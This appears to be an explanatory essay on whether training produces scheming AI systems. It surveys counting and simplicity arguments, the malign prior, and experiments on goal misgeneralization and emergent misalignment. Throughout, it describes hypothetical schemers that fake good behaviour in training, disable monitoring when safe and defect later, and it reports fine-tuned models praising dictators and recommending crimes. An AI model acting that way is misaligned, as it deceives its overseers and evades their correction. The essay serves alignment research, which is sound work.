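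Carlsmith replied that explicit goals do help explain human behaviour. People buy a plane ticket to New York because they want to go there and know the ticket will help. If an AI system plans in the same way, its goals are more than a convenient description. One of the essay's authors later said they hadn't meant to deny that some AI systems will have goals in a useful sense. They had argued against goal realism in case a reader still accepted some form of indifference reasoning.

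Counting weight settings can avoid part of this dispute. We could ask what share of the settings that do well in training produce a network that would disable its monitoring when it has a safe opportunity. This question is about behaviour, so answering it doesn't require a unique algorithm or a goal slot. The answer wouldn't quite be the share of schemers, since a network might disable its monitoring by mistake. Byrnes's argument, however, seems to require a goal that is separate from the rest of the system, because the number of goals cancels only if changing the goal leaves the rest working.

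Belrose and Pope add that developers only need systems that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet. They compare this to the evolution of frogs, where it didn't matter whether a frog aimed at flies or at small black dots, because snapping at either caught flies. But training only tests behavior in the situations that arise during training. A frog that moved to a place full of black pellets would show which target it had, and the argument for scheming concerns this sort of change.

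### Carlsmith's response

Carlsmith accepted that the principle of indifference has serious philosophical problems and that the hazy argument isn't rigorous. But he thought Belrose and Pope hadn't offered another way to reason when we know very little. If one of a town's 1,000 residents is a murderer and we know nothing else, it seems natural to spread our suspicion fairly widely, even though nobody designed the town to make each resident equally likely to be the murderer.

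Carlsmith imagines a city with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. If all we know is that Bob ate at a restaurant there, we should think it fairly likely that it was Chinese. If we then learn that Bob also went golfing last week, although the city has ten times as many cinemas as golf courses, counting would have misled us about the golf, but we would still have little reason to change our minds about the restaurant. Likewise, Carlsmith thinks it would have been reasonable to give overfitting substantial weight before seeing the evidence, and that the rarity of overfitting doesn't discredit counting in cases where we are still ignorant.

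The two questions about SGD seem more closely related than Bob's tastes in food and leisure. Overfitting and scheming both concern how a network that fits its training data behaves in new situations, and SGD's tendency to generalise well is evidence about that behaviour. Carlsmith accepts that it could be evidence. The question would then be what property SGD favours, and whether schemers lack it. If the property is consistent behaviour, a schemer might have it too, since it pursues the same goal before and after training. If the property is simplicity, the question is again whether a schemer is simpler.

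Belrose and Pope do offer some direct evidence against scheming. They say that deep networks work like collections of shallower ones, which would struggle with the long chains of reasoning that scheming seems to need. They also cite networks' bias toward functions whose outputs vary little when their inputs change, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour sharply in response to subtle signs that it could escape.

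The measurements on small logical functions support the claim that this second bias exists, but they don't clearly show that it applies to schemers. A function whose output depends on a single input variable has an average sensitivity of only 1, and networks learn it easily. Whether a schemer's switch would be hard to learn depends on how many subtle cues it had to combine, and on whether the system already recognised those cues for other reasons. The argument about chains of reasoning is also weaker for models that write out intermediate steps.

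Belrose and Pope conclude that the probability of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less. A figure that low needs positive evidence that training avoids schemers, and refuting the strict counting argument doesn't provide it. Carlsmith also noted that the essay leaves out two arguments that depend on the path training takes. In one, a system acquires a goal of its own early on and starts scheming once it understands its situation. In the other, training shifts the system toward the high-reward goal nearest to its current one. Both arguments depend partly on the number of possible schemers, but neither treats training as a random draw. Carlsmith said he would pay less attention to counting arguments if researchers had good evidence about SGD's biases.

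### Drawing from the space of all minds

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, brought a related argument to a wide audience. The book's companion website gives this reason why an AI would pursue something other than what its developers trained it for: "Because there are many ways to perform well in training."

A reviewer in the discussion under Belrose and Pope's essay objected to this reasoning. If a biased coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses, nearly every possible guess about its bias is wrong, but we can still be confident that its probability of heads is close to 0.6. The number of wrong answers doesn't matter once the evidence favours some answers much more than others. Another participant replied that one can multiply the number of possibilities by their probabilities, and that every reasonable attempt to do this for networks assigns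 most of the probability to goals people wouldn't want. The reviewer asked why the same argument doesn't rule out image classifiers and helpful chatbots, which also depend on networks generalising as intended.

Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, compares the argument to one that creationists use against evolution. Creationists calculate that a working protein is astronomically unlikely to assemble at random, ignoring that evolution keeps and modifies what already works. For example, the proteins for seeing red and green are about 96% alike, so producing one from the other is far easier than producing either from nothing. Gyges thinks arguments about the vast space of possible minds make the same mistake. Developers start from existing systems and human data and take fairly small steps, so the minds they reach aren't random draws from that space.

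This is a good objection to any argument that relies on the size of that space alone. It is weaker against Byrnes's version, because selecting for good behaviour couldn't favour good goals if every long-term goal led a capable system to behave equally well in training. Gyges's point about small steps may matter more, since training also shapes a system before it can scheme, when its goals still affect how it behaves. But the goals it acquires then could still be the wrong ones, as in the first of Carlsmith's path-dependent arguments. Gyges accepts that careless developers could cause a disaster and rejects only the claim that disaster is inevitable.

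Participants in a May 2026 discussion on the forum LessWrong disagreed over how much the choice of space matters. One argued that friendly minds make up a tiny share of almost any space unless we build a lot of specific information into the probabilities. Another replied, by analogy, that hardly any of the DNA sequences that would produce a creature at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet evolution produces legs easily. The same participant added that nobody knows how hard it is to set up a training process that reliably produces friendliness. The training data and the reward add a lot of specific information to the probabilities, so friendly minds could have a tiny share before training and a large one afterwards.

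### A measure that would match training

If training selected networks in proportion to their share of weight space, the probability of getting a schemer after training on data S would be

P(schemer | S) = P(schemers that fit S) / P(S)

As in the earlier formula for single functions, P measures weight settings by the distribution training starts from. The formula doesn't rely on indifference or require a choice of universal machine. Overfitting isn't a problem for it either, since the functions that overfit mostly had a small share in the measurements on small networks.

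Applying the formula to a large language model would be difficult. The starting distribution for later stages of training is centred on the pretrained weights, and settings that lead to good or bad goals could be much more common there than among random weights. The formula also depends on gradient descent selecting by volume, and volume may reliably predict only large differences in probability. Schemers and non-schemers behave alike in training by definition, so if they also had similar volumes, the choice of optimiser and the order of the data might determine which one training produces.

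Researchers can compare volumes in small cases, as Scherlis and Belrose did for a normally trained network and one penalised for doing well on held-out images. This is the right kind of comparison, but it involves overfitting rather than scheming. The penalised network failed on images much like its training images, whereas a schemer would behave well on familiar inputs and differ only where it saw an opportunity. To make the same comparison for scheming, researchers would first need a trained network that they knew was a schemer.

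## Whether a scheming system is a shorter program

Suppose training did follow the universal prior, so that each extra bit in a system's program halved the chance that training would produce it. To predict a system's goals, we would still have to know which goals belong to short programs. In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger argues that schemers have an advantage in simplicity because a schemer can have any simple goal, while an aligned system needs the particular goal its developers intended.

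### Hubinger's argument from simple goals

Hubinger assumes that training is so demanding that a system does well only if it fully understands what its developers want. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin in a video game, but the coin was always at the right edge of the screen, so the agent learned to go right. Developers can fix this by moving the coin, and Hubinger supposes that they keep fixing such failures until none are left. Schemers and aligned systems then behave identically in training, so which kind it produces depends on the biases of the training process.

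He then imagines each system as a model of the world, a procedure for planning and a goal, so that its program length is

L = W + P + G

with one term for each part. Every system that does well needs roughly the same W and P, which leaves only G to compare. An aligned system could contain a full specification of the intended goal. It could also contain a pointer, an instruction to find out what the developers want and pursue that. A pointer is usually shorter, but it has to pick out the right thing. A duckling that follows the first thing it sees has a very short pointer to its mother, which fails if a human raised it. The schemer's goal might be no more than "gold coins", pursued over the long term. As the intended goal gets more complicated, both kinds of aligned system need more bits and the schemer doesn't, so Hubinger expects the schemer to have the shortest program eventually.

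Hubinger argues that a schemer's program needn't be longer just because the schemer has to keep track of its developers' goal as well as its own. The weights don't have to store the developers' goal separately, because the schemer can work out how to please the developers from its model of the world each time it runs. It can hold the result in its activations, the temporary numbers a network computes along the way. This extra computation makes the schemer slower.

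Hubinger doesn't know how large the schemer's advantage is. He thinks developers might overcome a ten-bit advantage with something like ensembling, which combines several networks, but might have to redesign training completely if the advantage is 10,000 bits. In the comments on *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, he added that a gap of only one or two bits in either direction would surprise him for almost any training setup.

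### What a simpler goal could save

Carlsmith thinks that schemers can probably have simpler goals, but that the difference in simplicity may be very small. The intended goal might already be simple, such as getting gold coins during the current episode. Hubinger himself has suggested, with coauthors, that accurate next-word prediction is about as simple a goal as the simplest long-term ones.

Carlsmith uses the size of a large language model to estimate how much a schemer would save by leaving a complicated concept such as honesty out of its goal. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters (weights), uses at most 1% of them for concepts as complex as honesty, and represents at least 10,000 such concepts. Each concept then takes at most about a million parameters, so leaving out honesty would save no more than a millionth of the network.

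Even this is too generous, because a schemer has to understand honesty to fake it. Robert Kirk made a similar point in a comment on *How likely is deceptive alignment?*. To plan to do well in training, a schemer needs some pointer to the training objective within its model of the world, and an aligned system could use the same pointer as its goal. The relevant length is therefore that of the code needed to pursue a concept the system already has.

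To estimate how many extra parameters an intended goal needs, Carlsmith pictures the concepts as entries in a numbered database, with the goal stored as an entry number. If there are 2^50 concepts, or about 10^15, a 50-bit number can identify any of them. At one parameter per bit, the entry number for a typical intended goal needs at most about 50 more parameters than the one for the simplest goal. In a trillion-parameter network, that is one parameter in 20 billion. Carlsmith expects the details of such an argument to be tricky and doesn't rely on the exact figure.

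Whether 50 parameters is a small difference depends on why training favours simplicity. Carlsmith is most convinced by the explanation that a simpler algorithm leaves more parameters for other things that increase reward. In that case, 50 parameters out of a trillion would hardly matter. But if training followed the universal prior, 50 bits would change the odds by a factor of 2^50, about 10^15. Carlsmith's estimate therefore weakens the simplicity argument only if training favours short programs much less strongly than the universal prior does. Carlsmith doesn't assume that SGD selects models in proportion to their simplicity, but Hubinger's comparison seems to depend on something close to that assumption.

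The schemer may also need parts that an aligned system lacks. It has to reason about how reward serves its goal and when to stop cooperating, and Carlsmith suggests that this could take extra parameters as well as extra time. If the planning procedure can already do such reasoning, the schemer might need almost nothing extra. Kirk doubted that the addition would be so small, since the system needs some conception of the long term and the ability to plan that far ahead. Some goals that work well in training, such as wrapping up a task when time is nearly over, also have no obvious long-term version.

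### Combining length and number

There may be many schemer programs for each aligned one, so we have to combine their lengths with their number. Suppose the aligned program has L bits and there are N schemer programs, each with L + d bits. The aligned program has weight 2^-L and the schemers together have weight N × 2^-(L+d), so the odds of getting a schemer are

N × 2^-d

If N = 2^20, or about a million, and each schemer program is 25 bits longer than the aligned one, the odds of a schemer are 2^-5, or 1 to 32. If each is 15 bits longer, the odds are 2^5, or 32 to 1. Shortening each schemer program by ten bits, little more than one character of ordinary text, therefore raises the probability of a schemer from 3% to 97%. Yet even when the difference is 15 bits, the aligned program is about 33,000 times as probable as any single schemer program.

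N and d aren't independent. Telling a million goals apart takes about 20 bits per goal, so the number of goals cancels out of the odds, as it did in Byrnes's version of the counting argument. If the schemer's extra reasoning takes s bits and the aligned system's goal takes a bits, the odds of a schemer against an aligned system are 2^(a − s) to 1. These odds are 1 to 32 if the extra reasoning takes five bits more than the intended goal, and 32 to 1 if it takes five bits fewer. To know which system is more probable, we would need to know a and s to within a few bits. Carlsmith's database suggests that a might be at most about 50, given a good model of the world, but neither Carlsmith nor Hubinger gives a figure for s.

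### Changing the universal machine

These lengths also depend on the universal machine. Switching from machine U to another can lengthen the schemer's program by up to the machine constant and shorten the aligned program by as much, or the reverse, so the difference between their lengths can change by up to twice that constant. The constant can be hundreds of bits, and a ten-bit change in the difference can turn odds of 32 to 1 into odds of 1 to 32.

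An extreme example shows that the theory allows such a reversal. Suppose the aligned program takes 1,000 bits on U and each of the 2^20 schemer programs takes 1,015, so the odds are 32 to 1 in favour of a schemer. Now suppose we change the machine as in the earlier coin-toss example, so that a single 1 runs the aligned system and a 0 runs the rest of the input on U. The aligned program now takes one bit and each schemer program takes 1,016, so the odds of a schemer fall to about 2^-995. If the 1 ran one of the schemers instead, a schemer would be nearly certain, and the machine would be universal in either case.

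The convergence reply that Neth examines doesn't help here, because the two systems give the same answers throughout training. Each example multiplies their weights by the same factor, so the odds between them remain those set by the choice of universal machine.

A defender could reply that nobody would use such a contrived machine and that natural ones, such as ordinary programming languages, roughly agree. This reply relies on the view that simplicity is objective and that the various measures all track it imperfectly, which Carlsmith calls "simplicity realism". He grants that different measures often give similar results, but doesn't assume that the view is true. *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* also lists as unanswered the question of whether the free choice of machine makes complexity subjective.

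A million alternating bits have a much shorter program than a million coin tosses in any ordinary programming language, but the exact length of a given program depends much more on the language. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) reports that the shortest known programs for the Game of Life take 6, 32, 39 or 96 bytes, depending on the language. Even the gap between 32 and 39 bytes is 56 bits, a factor of about 7 × 10^16 in prior weight. Switching languages wouldn't affect the odds if it shortened every program by the same number of bits, but a language with good commands for grids shortens a program about grids more than one about people's wishes.

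The reply from natural machines would therefore work if the schemer's advantage were thousands of bits. A full specification of human values, written from scratch, might well be that long. But if both systems already represent those values in their models of the world, that part of the length cancels, and the remaining advantage may be a few dozen bits. Program lengths can easily differ by that much from one natural machine to another.

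### Measuring length from a pretrained model

Another way to avoid an arbitrary machine is to measure length relative to what a pretrained model already represents, as Ebtekar and colleagues do. A model trained on a vast amount of human writing might need only a short pointer to the concept of being helpful.

This makes the comparison less arbitrary, since the contents of a particular network are a matter of fact. It should also reduce the machine constant, because the background information can include descriptions of the common programming languages, and switching between them then takes only a pointer. However, it also reduces the difference in length we are trying to measure, and the remaining constant could still be larger than that difference.

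Suppose that in Carlsmith's illustrative database, the intended goal is entry 12,634 and some goal suitable for a schemer is among the first 100. The intended goal's entry number has 14 binary digits, and the schemer goal's has at most seven. If we ignore the bits that mark where each number ends, the simplest schemer goal saves at least seven bits, which gives it an advantage of at least 128 to 1 before we count the bits for the schemer's extra reasoning. Other schemer goals add to the schemers' total weight, but the weights of all the entries can't add up to more than 1. The odds of a schemer are therefore at most 2^(14 − s), where s is the number of bits the extra reasoning takes. If it took 20 bits, an aligned system would be at least 64 times as probable as all the schemers combined.

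The entry numbers are invented, and nobody knows which concepts a network could most easily turn into goals. Carlsmith also doubts the argument's prediction that, if training selects very strongly for simple goals and the path it takes doesn't matter, the resulting schemer would have the simplest possible long-term goal. That goal might be to maximise hydrogen, even if training was entirely about gold coins. One could answer that concepts that matter in training become easier to use as goals, so the schemer would want something to do with gold. But the intended goal and the reward also matter in training, so they would become easier to use as goals too.

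Strong selection for simple goals might also remove part of the motive for scheming. A system that behaves well to protect its goal would gain little if training kept simplifying the goal anyway. Carlsmith reports Hubinger's response that the system could reason about what kind of model training favours, and might behave well because it has some chance of being the model with the best inductive biases. Carlsmith isn't sure why a system would believe this if it could tell that its goal wasn't yet as simple as possible.

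### The cost in speed

Hubinger accepts that a schemer would run more slowly than an aligned system, a difference that Solomonoff's prior ignores. An aligned system either acts on its goal directly or first looks up what its pointer refers to. A schemer has to work out that it should pursue the training objective for now to get its gold coins later. Hubinger calls the schemer's slowness a real source of hope, though not a great one.

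How much the delay matters depends on how training penalizes running time. Levin's measure adds one bit for each doubling of the running time, so a schemer that runs 10% longer gets a penalty of about 0.14 bits, which would rarely decide the outcome. A network, however, has a fixed number of layers, which Hubinger describes as more of a hard limit on time than a gradual penalty. Extra reasoning would displace something useful if the task already uses every layer, but it might carry no penalty if there are layers to spare.

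Hubinger doubts that developers would choose a strong bias toward speed. He cites an experiment with translation models of different sizes, in which the smallest models that fitted the training data almost perfectly did worst on new data, and larger ones did better. He thinks this is because real-world data follow a simplicity prior and not a speed prior. But the experiment doesn't separate the two priors very well, because the smallest network that fits the data is both the fastest and the one with the fewest parameters. The result therefore counts as much against favoring fewer parameters as against favoring speed.

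Models that write out their reasoning might be under a different kind of pressure. If training rewards short reasoning on each input, it would discourage deceptive planning on easy inputs, where the planning is unnecessary. Hubinger thinks this could help, but he also thinks deception might still be the easiest way to do well on hard inputs.

### The malign prior

Xu's post sets out an argument by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano that the universal prior is "malign", meaning that agents with goals of their own could control some of its predictions. If training followed the prior exactly, it might have this problem too.

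The argument starts from the fact that a very short program can simulate an entire universe. Xu guesses that the rules of the Game of Life, a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life and an instruction for reading off an output would take about 16 bytes in total. The prior doesn't penalize long running times, so the simulation can continue until intelligent beings evolve and come to understand their world. They might work out that someone in another universe is using the universal prior to make an important decision. They could then make their universe's output match that person's observations, which would keep their program's weight high, and change the output when the decision came.

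The program contains no instructions to deceive anyone. The beings devise their plan while the program runs, so the plan adds nothing to the program's length, just as the schemer's plan adds nothing in Hubinger's argument. Xu estimates that the observations that single out the person's situation would take at least a million bytes to describe, so a few hundred bytes for a universe would be a small part of any program that predicted them. Solomonoff's regret bound limits how much damage the beings could do, because their program loses weight whenever it predicts badly. But one bad prediction might be enough if it affected an important decision.

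All this takes an enormous amount of computation. A penalty on the logarithm of running time might not rule it out, since a simulation of 10^120 steps would add only about 400 bits, or 50 bytes, to the penalty. But no neural network could run such a simulation, because a network performs a fixed number of operations before giving an answer. Xu accepts that the argument might be irrelevant in practice because the prior is so hard to compute. Carlsmith gives little weight to arguments that assume unlimited searches over programs.

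Others think a version of the argument could apply to real systems. According to Xu, Christiano has made roughly the same argument about the implicit prior of neural networks. A reviewer of Xu's post argued that a powerful AI wouldn't need to run the simulations. It might conclude by reasoning that it is in one and try to please whoever is running it. This argument is about what a very capable system might come to believe, and it doesn't show that training selects malign programs. Wyeth (2025) still has many reservations about the malign prior argument but, in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, takes it more seriously than before, partly because Solomonoff induction doesn't model itself as running on a computer inside the world it predicts. A commenter on Wyeth's post noted that any machine we could build would use an approximation of Solomonoff induction, which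 might or might not have the same problem.

Hubinger cited Xu's post in October 2023, in the discussion under Belrose's essay *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023). Belrose had said there that a simplicity prior, if anything, seemed like good news for alignment. Hubinger disagreed, writing that essentially all of his hope about networks' inductive biases came from their "not being like an actual simplicity prior". (The comment is signed "evhub", the account that published his talk.) Belrose denied having meant "simple" in Solomonoff's sense, and said it would be shocking if networks' bias had anything to do with Kolmogorov complexity.

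So neither of them relied on the universal prior to produce aligned systems. However, Hubinger had predicted in his talk that developers would move toward stronger simplicity biases, because models with such biases generalise better. Carlsmith gives a reason to doubt that this would extend to goals. A preference for simple explanations helps a system predict the world if the world's patterns are simple, but a goal isn't a prediction, so a simpler goal is no more accurate.

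## Experiments on which rule or goal a network learns

Researchers can measure which rules a network tends to learn by training it on data that several rules fit equally well, then testing it on inputs where those rules give different answers. However, nobody has measured how many bits a schemer's goal or its extra reasoning would take.

### Shortcuts in images and games

Shah and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, gave each training example several features, any one of which was enough to predict the label. In one dataset, a single cut-off on one feature separated the two classes. The classes alternated in five bands along each of the other features, so a rule based on one of those features had to change its answer four times. Shah and colleagues measured complexity by the number of straight pieces a classifier needs, which makes the single cut-off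 the simplest rule.

The networks relied entirely on that rule. When Shah and colleagues shuffled the simplest feature across examples, the networks ranked a random example of one class above a random example of the other only half the time, which is chance. When they shuffled all the other features instead, the networks still ranked every pair correctly. Three kinds of network gave this result, and adding more of the complex features didn't change it.

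A rule with one cut-off also takes a shorter program than a rule with four, so the result is consistent with a bias toward short programs, as well as with several other biases. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) add in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that "feature" has no general, rigorous definition, which is why experiments like this one use partly artificial data.

CoinRun, the coin game that Hubinger mentions, is the best-known example of something like a goal. The agent must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which gives the only reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco and colleagues (2021) put the coin at the right-hand end of every training level, so "get the coin" and "go to the end" earned the same reward. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent often ignored it and went to the end. "Go to the end"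 is probably the shorter program, since it doesn't require the agent to recognise a coin. Another agent, trained in mazes where the cheese was always in the top right corner, kept going to that corner after the cheese had moved.

An agent can also run into the coin by accident. The paper *CoinRun* (2023) tested a standard agent on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of them, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent, and the paper suggests that this small difference may only reflect skill at avoiding monsters and lava. A modified agent got the coin in 71.70% of the levels, although it never received a reward on levels where the two rules disagreed. The training method can therefore affect which rule an agent learns, even when both rules fit the rewards equally well.

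Fairly small changes to the levels also made a difference. Langosco and colleagues trained agents with the coin placed randomly in different shares of the levels, and the agents ignored the coin less often as that share rose. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins spread over only the rightmost 20% of the level learned to find coins anywhere, including places where it had never seen one. This is compatible with a strong simplicity bias. However short "go to the end" is, it no longer fits once it fails to earn the reward on some levels, and simplicity then matters only among the rules that still fit.

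Hubinger treats the agent's mistake in the game as a failure that developers would fix, leaving schemers among the remaining candidates. A critic of the argument for scheming can reply that a little variety in the levels was enough to teach the intended rule, so developers can easily override a preference for simpler rules. The results support the critic about failures that developers can see, but they don't test Hubinger's case. The agent's mistake became visible as soon as the coin moved, whereas a schemer would get the coin wherever the developers put it. The results also don't show that the agent had a goal, since moving right could just be a habit.

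### How much data it takes to give up a shortcut

In these experiments the simpler rule did as well in training as the intended one. Often a shortcut is simpler but less accurate, and a learner has to trade one against the other. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, propose that networks make this trade as if they were compressing the training labels. A rule's total score on N examples is

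L + N × h

where L is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, and h is the average number of bits needed to encode a label with the rule's help. The learner should pick the rule with the lowest total. When there are few examples, L matters most and the simpler rule wins. As N grows, the more accurate rule eventually wins. If rule 1 is simpler and rule 2 more accurate, the switch comes at

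N = (L₂ − L₁) / (h₁ − h₂)

Marty and colleagues tested this on small pictures of handwritten digits, each coloured red or green. The network had to learn whether the digit was at least 5. In one experiment, the colour matched the label 75% of the time. In another, red went with high digits in half the pictures and with low digits in the other half, so colour alone was useless. A column of 32 pixels at the edge of the picture, called a watermark, showed which pairing applied. Each pairing had its own 50 random watermarks, so a network that learned all 100 could work out every label from the colour and watermark. Marty and colleagues also flipped 15% of the labels in this experiment, so that the digit's shape was no longer a perfect guide.

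The accuracies and bits per label below follow from this design, assuming that the network has learned each rule perfectly:

| Experiment | Rule | Labels it gets right | Bits per label (h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour shortcut | Colour | 75% | 0.81 |
| Colour shortcut | Shape of the digit | 100% | 0 |
| Watermark | Shape of the digit | 85% | 0.61 |
| Watermark | Watermark and colour | 100% | 0 |

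If the shape rule takes 810 more bits to describe than the colour rule, the formula predicts that the network will switch from colour to shape at about 1,000 examples. If colour were a more reliable shortcut, matching the label 90% of the time, h for the colour rule would drop to 0.47 bits and the network would keep using colour until about 1,700 examples.

To estimate L, Marty and colleagues trained networks on data in which only one feature was informative. They started with a few examples, used the trained network to predict the next batch, retrained it with that batch included, and repeated this. L is the total number of extra bits the predictions took before the network fully learned the rule. They then trained new networks on the full task, with datasets of many sizes, and found the size at which each network began to rely more on the other feature.

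Across all versions of the task, the predicted switching points were close to the observed ones, with a correlation of 0.976. Networks switched to the digit's shape earlier when the colour was less reliable, and switched away from the shape later when there were more watermark patterns. Real networks switched gradually, though, and used a mixture of both features near the switching point. All the networks were small, with two hidden layers of 256 units.

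However, L here measures how many examples a particular kind of network needs to learn a rule, not the length of the program that computes it. Parity, for example, has a short program but would have a huge L for a network that struggles to learn it. The watermark rule may be another example. A program could list its 100 patterns in 3,200 bits, and a program that reads handwriting could easily be longer, yet the networks learned the handwriting first. So the study is good evidence that networks trade ease of learning against accuracy, but it gives little support to the claim that they favour short programs.

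More data helped the networks learn the intended rule in the colour experiment but hurt in the watermark experiment, where the intended rule was the simpler one. The networks stopped using it once they had enough data to benefit from the watermarks. A bias toward simplicity can therefore keep a network using the intended rule when a more complicated rule fits the training labels better.

Marty and colleagues also suggest that pretraining lowers L for rules that use what a model has already learned. An older paper, *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020), shows how large this effect can be. It describes fine-tuning RoBERTa, a language model, on sentences that a surface rule and a linguistic rule both classified correctly. The surface rule might be whether the sentence contains "the", and the linguistic rule whether its main verb ends in "-ing". A program written from scratch needs only a word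 search for the surface rule but some kind of grammar for the linguistic one. RoBERTa learned to represent linguistic features fairly early in pretraining, and with much more pretraining it came to prefer rules based on them, even though those rules need longer programs when written from scratch.

### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

Fine-tuned language models allow a comparison closer to the dispute about goals. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. As Nadaf recounts in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), the model began praising dictators and recommending crimes in answers unrelated to code, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. It gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% on a wider set of 48. When Betley and colleagues presented the same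 code as material for a security course, most of this behaviour disappeared.

At least two rules fit the training examples. The narrow rule is to write insecure code and otherwise behave as before, and the general rule is to behave badly everywhere. It isn't obvious which is simpler. If the model already has a general notion of bad behaviour, the narrow rule is longer because it also needs a condition for when to misbehave. But the general rule changes the model's answers to far more questions.

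Anna Soligo and colleagues compared the two solutions in 2026. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that Soligo's team found the general solution much easier to reach than the narrow one, as judged by efficiency and stability. This kind of comparison requires one model with each disposition, both fine-tuned from the same starting point to do well on the same examples. Researchers can then check which model gets a lower training loss for a given size of weight change, and which model's loss rises less after small random changes to its weights.

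This measures inductive bias very directly, since both dispositions fit the data. It doesn't require choosing a universal machine or guessing how many bits each disposition takes. The measurements also relate to known properties of training. A solution that needs only a small weight change is easier for gradient descent to reach and gets a smaller penalty from weight decay. A solution that persists under random changes to its weights probably occupies a larger volume, which would favour it if the volume hypothesis is right.

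Zhang and colleagues also looked for the narrow solution, by fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice with 29 schedules for raising and lowering the step size. A model that had learned the narrow solution would have fitted the training data at least as well as the others and behaved better on other questions. They found no clear example of such a model. In most of their experiments, broad misbehaviour increased as the training loss fell. The schedules were all variations on two standard types, so a very different training method might still produce the narrow solution.

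Nadaf's experiments suggest one reason the general solution is easier to reach. Nadaf had a 14-billion-parameter model read the same responses twice, first after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and then after one describing the speaker as careful. Because the words were identical, the difference in the model's activations reflected who was supposedly speaking. Across four unrelated subjects, these differences lay in far more similar directions than random ones would. Removing the shared directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions changed nothing. Adding the shared directions to a model that had never been fine-tuned produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

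So the model could already represent a reckless speaker before fine-tuning, and training on the bad examples drew on that representation. But removing these directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour, so the experiment doesn't show that the narrow solution becomes easy to reach once the general one is blocked. Nadaf also checked whether the directions were unusually flat, meaning that movement along them barely changed the loss. The total curvature along a closely related set of directions in weight space was about seven times that of a matched random set. This counts against the simple volume explanation, in which the model learns broad misbehaviour because it lies along a flat direction. It doesn't contradict the comparison of stability, which concerned the finished solutions.

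### How general the misbehaviour is

The general rule may be a poor description of what these models learn. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested models on 822 prompts and used the original model's activations to measure each prompt's distance from the fine-tuning data. Answers tended to be less harmful as distance increased, with an average correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Li and colleagues calculated this from averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, which smooths out a lot of variation, so distance would predict the answer to any single prompt less well. Still, the results suggest that the models learn something between the narrow rule and the general one, a tendency to give harmful answers that weakens with distance from the fine-tuning data.

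Details that seem irrelevant to either rule also affect the result. Li and colleagues reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average by rewriting advice as code, and code as advice, while keeping the content the same. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, found that 40 examples of good financial advice seemed to correct a misaligned model and protect it from further bad training. But their good answers were much longer than their bad ones, and once they matched the lengths, they could make the corrected model misbehave again. Even the contrast with educational code isn't fully reliable. In Nadaf's own fine-tuning runs, 4.5% to 8.0% of answers were misaligned after training on the educational version, compared with 1.8% to 5.2% after training on plain insecure code.

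These experiments provide little evidence about long-term goals. Most of them score a model's answers to single questions, and a model that praises dictators need not have any plan for gaining power. The preference for the general solution is also between two dispositions that misbehave openly, whereas the dispute is about a schemer and an honest system that fit the same good examples. Researchers could measure the size of the weight changes and the stability for that pair too, but they would again need a known schemer.

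### A prior over characters

Anthropic's persona selection model is an attempt to explain why training on a narrow task can change a language model's behavior on other tasks. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that a language model learns to imitate many characters during pretraining, because predicting text requires predicting the people and fictional figures who produce it. Later training refines one character, the Assistant. They expect training on a response to make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give it.

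In its strictest form, the view treats fine-tuning as updating on evidence:

P(character | examples) ∝ P(character) × P(examples | character)

Suppose a malicious programmer starts out 1,000 times less probable than an honest one, but is twice as likely to write each insecure example. Ten examples multiply the odds by 1,024, making the two about equally probable. If the user asks for insecure code, an honest programmer would write it too, so the odds stay the same. This would explain why the security-course version had little effect in the original experiment. The narrow solution has a low probability on this account because few characters in human writing sabotage code but are decent in every other way. Marks and colleagues think this strict form of the account is somewhat too strong for the evidence.

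Researchers have found representations in language models that fit the general idea. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes a "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o. In pretraining text, it responded most strongly to quotes from morally questionable characters, and strengthening it made the model misbehave. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* describes another feature that weakens in misaligned models. Restoring it reduced the share of misaligned answers to below 1%. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) raised misalignment in four open models to as much as 62% by strengthening single features. They traced such features to stories about villains and domination.

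Li and colleagues argue that a change of character can't be the full explanation. In their fine-tuned models, harmfulness depended consistently on distance from the fine-tuning data, with an average correlation of −0.75. When they only told models to be evil, the relationship was inconsistent. The average correlation was −0.08, though one of the four prompted models showed a strong negative correlation. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that fine-tuning also damages a model's ability to keep characters distinct. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) points out that the persona selection model doesn't predict how coherent the new character will be. Characters could still play a large part, but these objections make it harder to predict a model's behaviour from the character alone.

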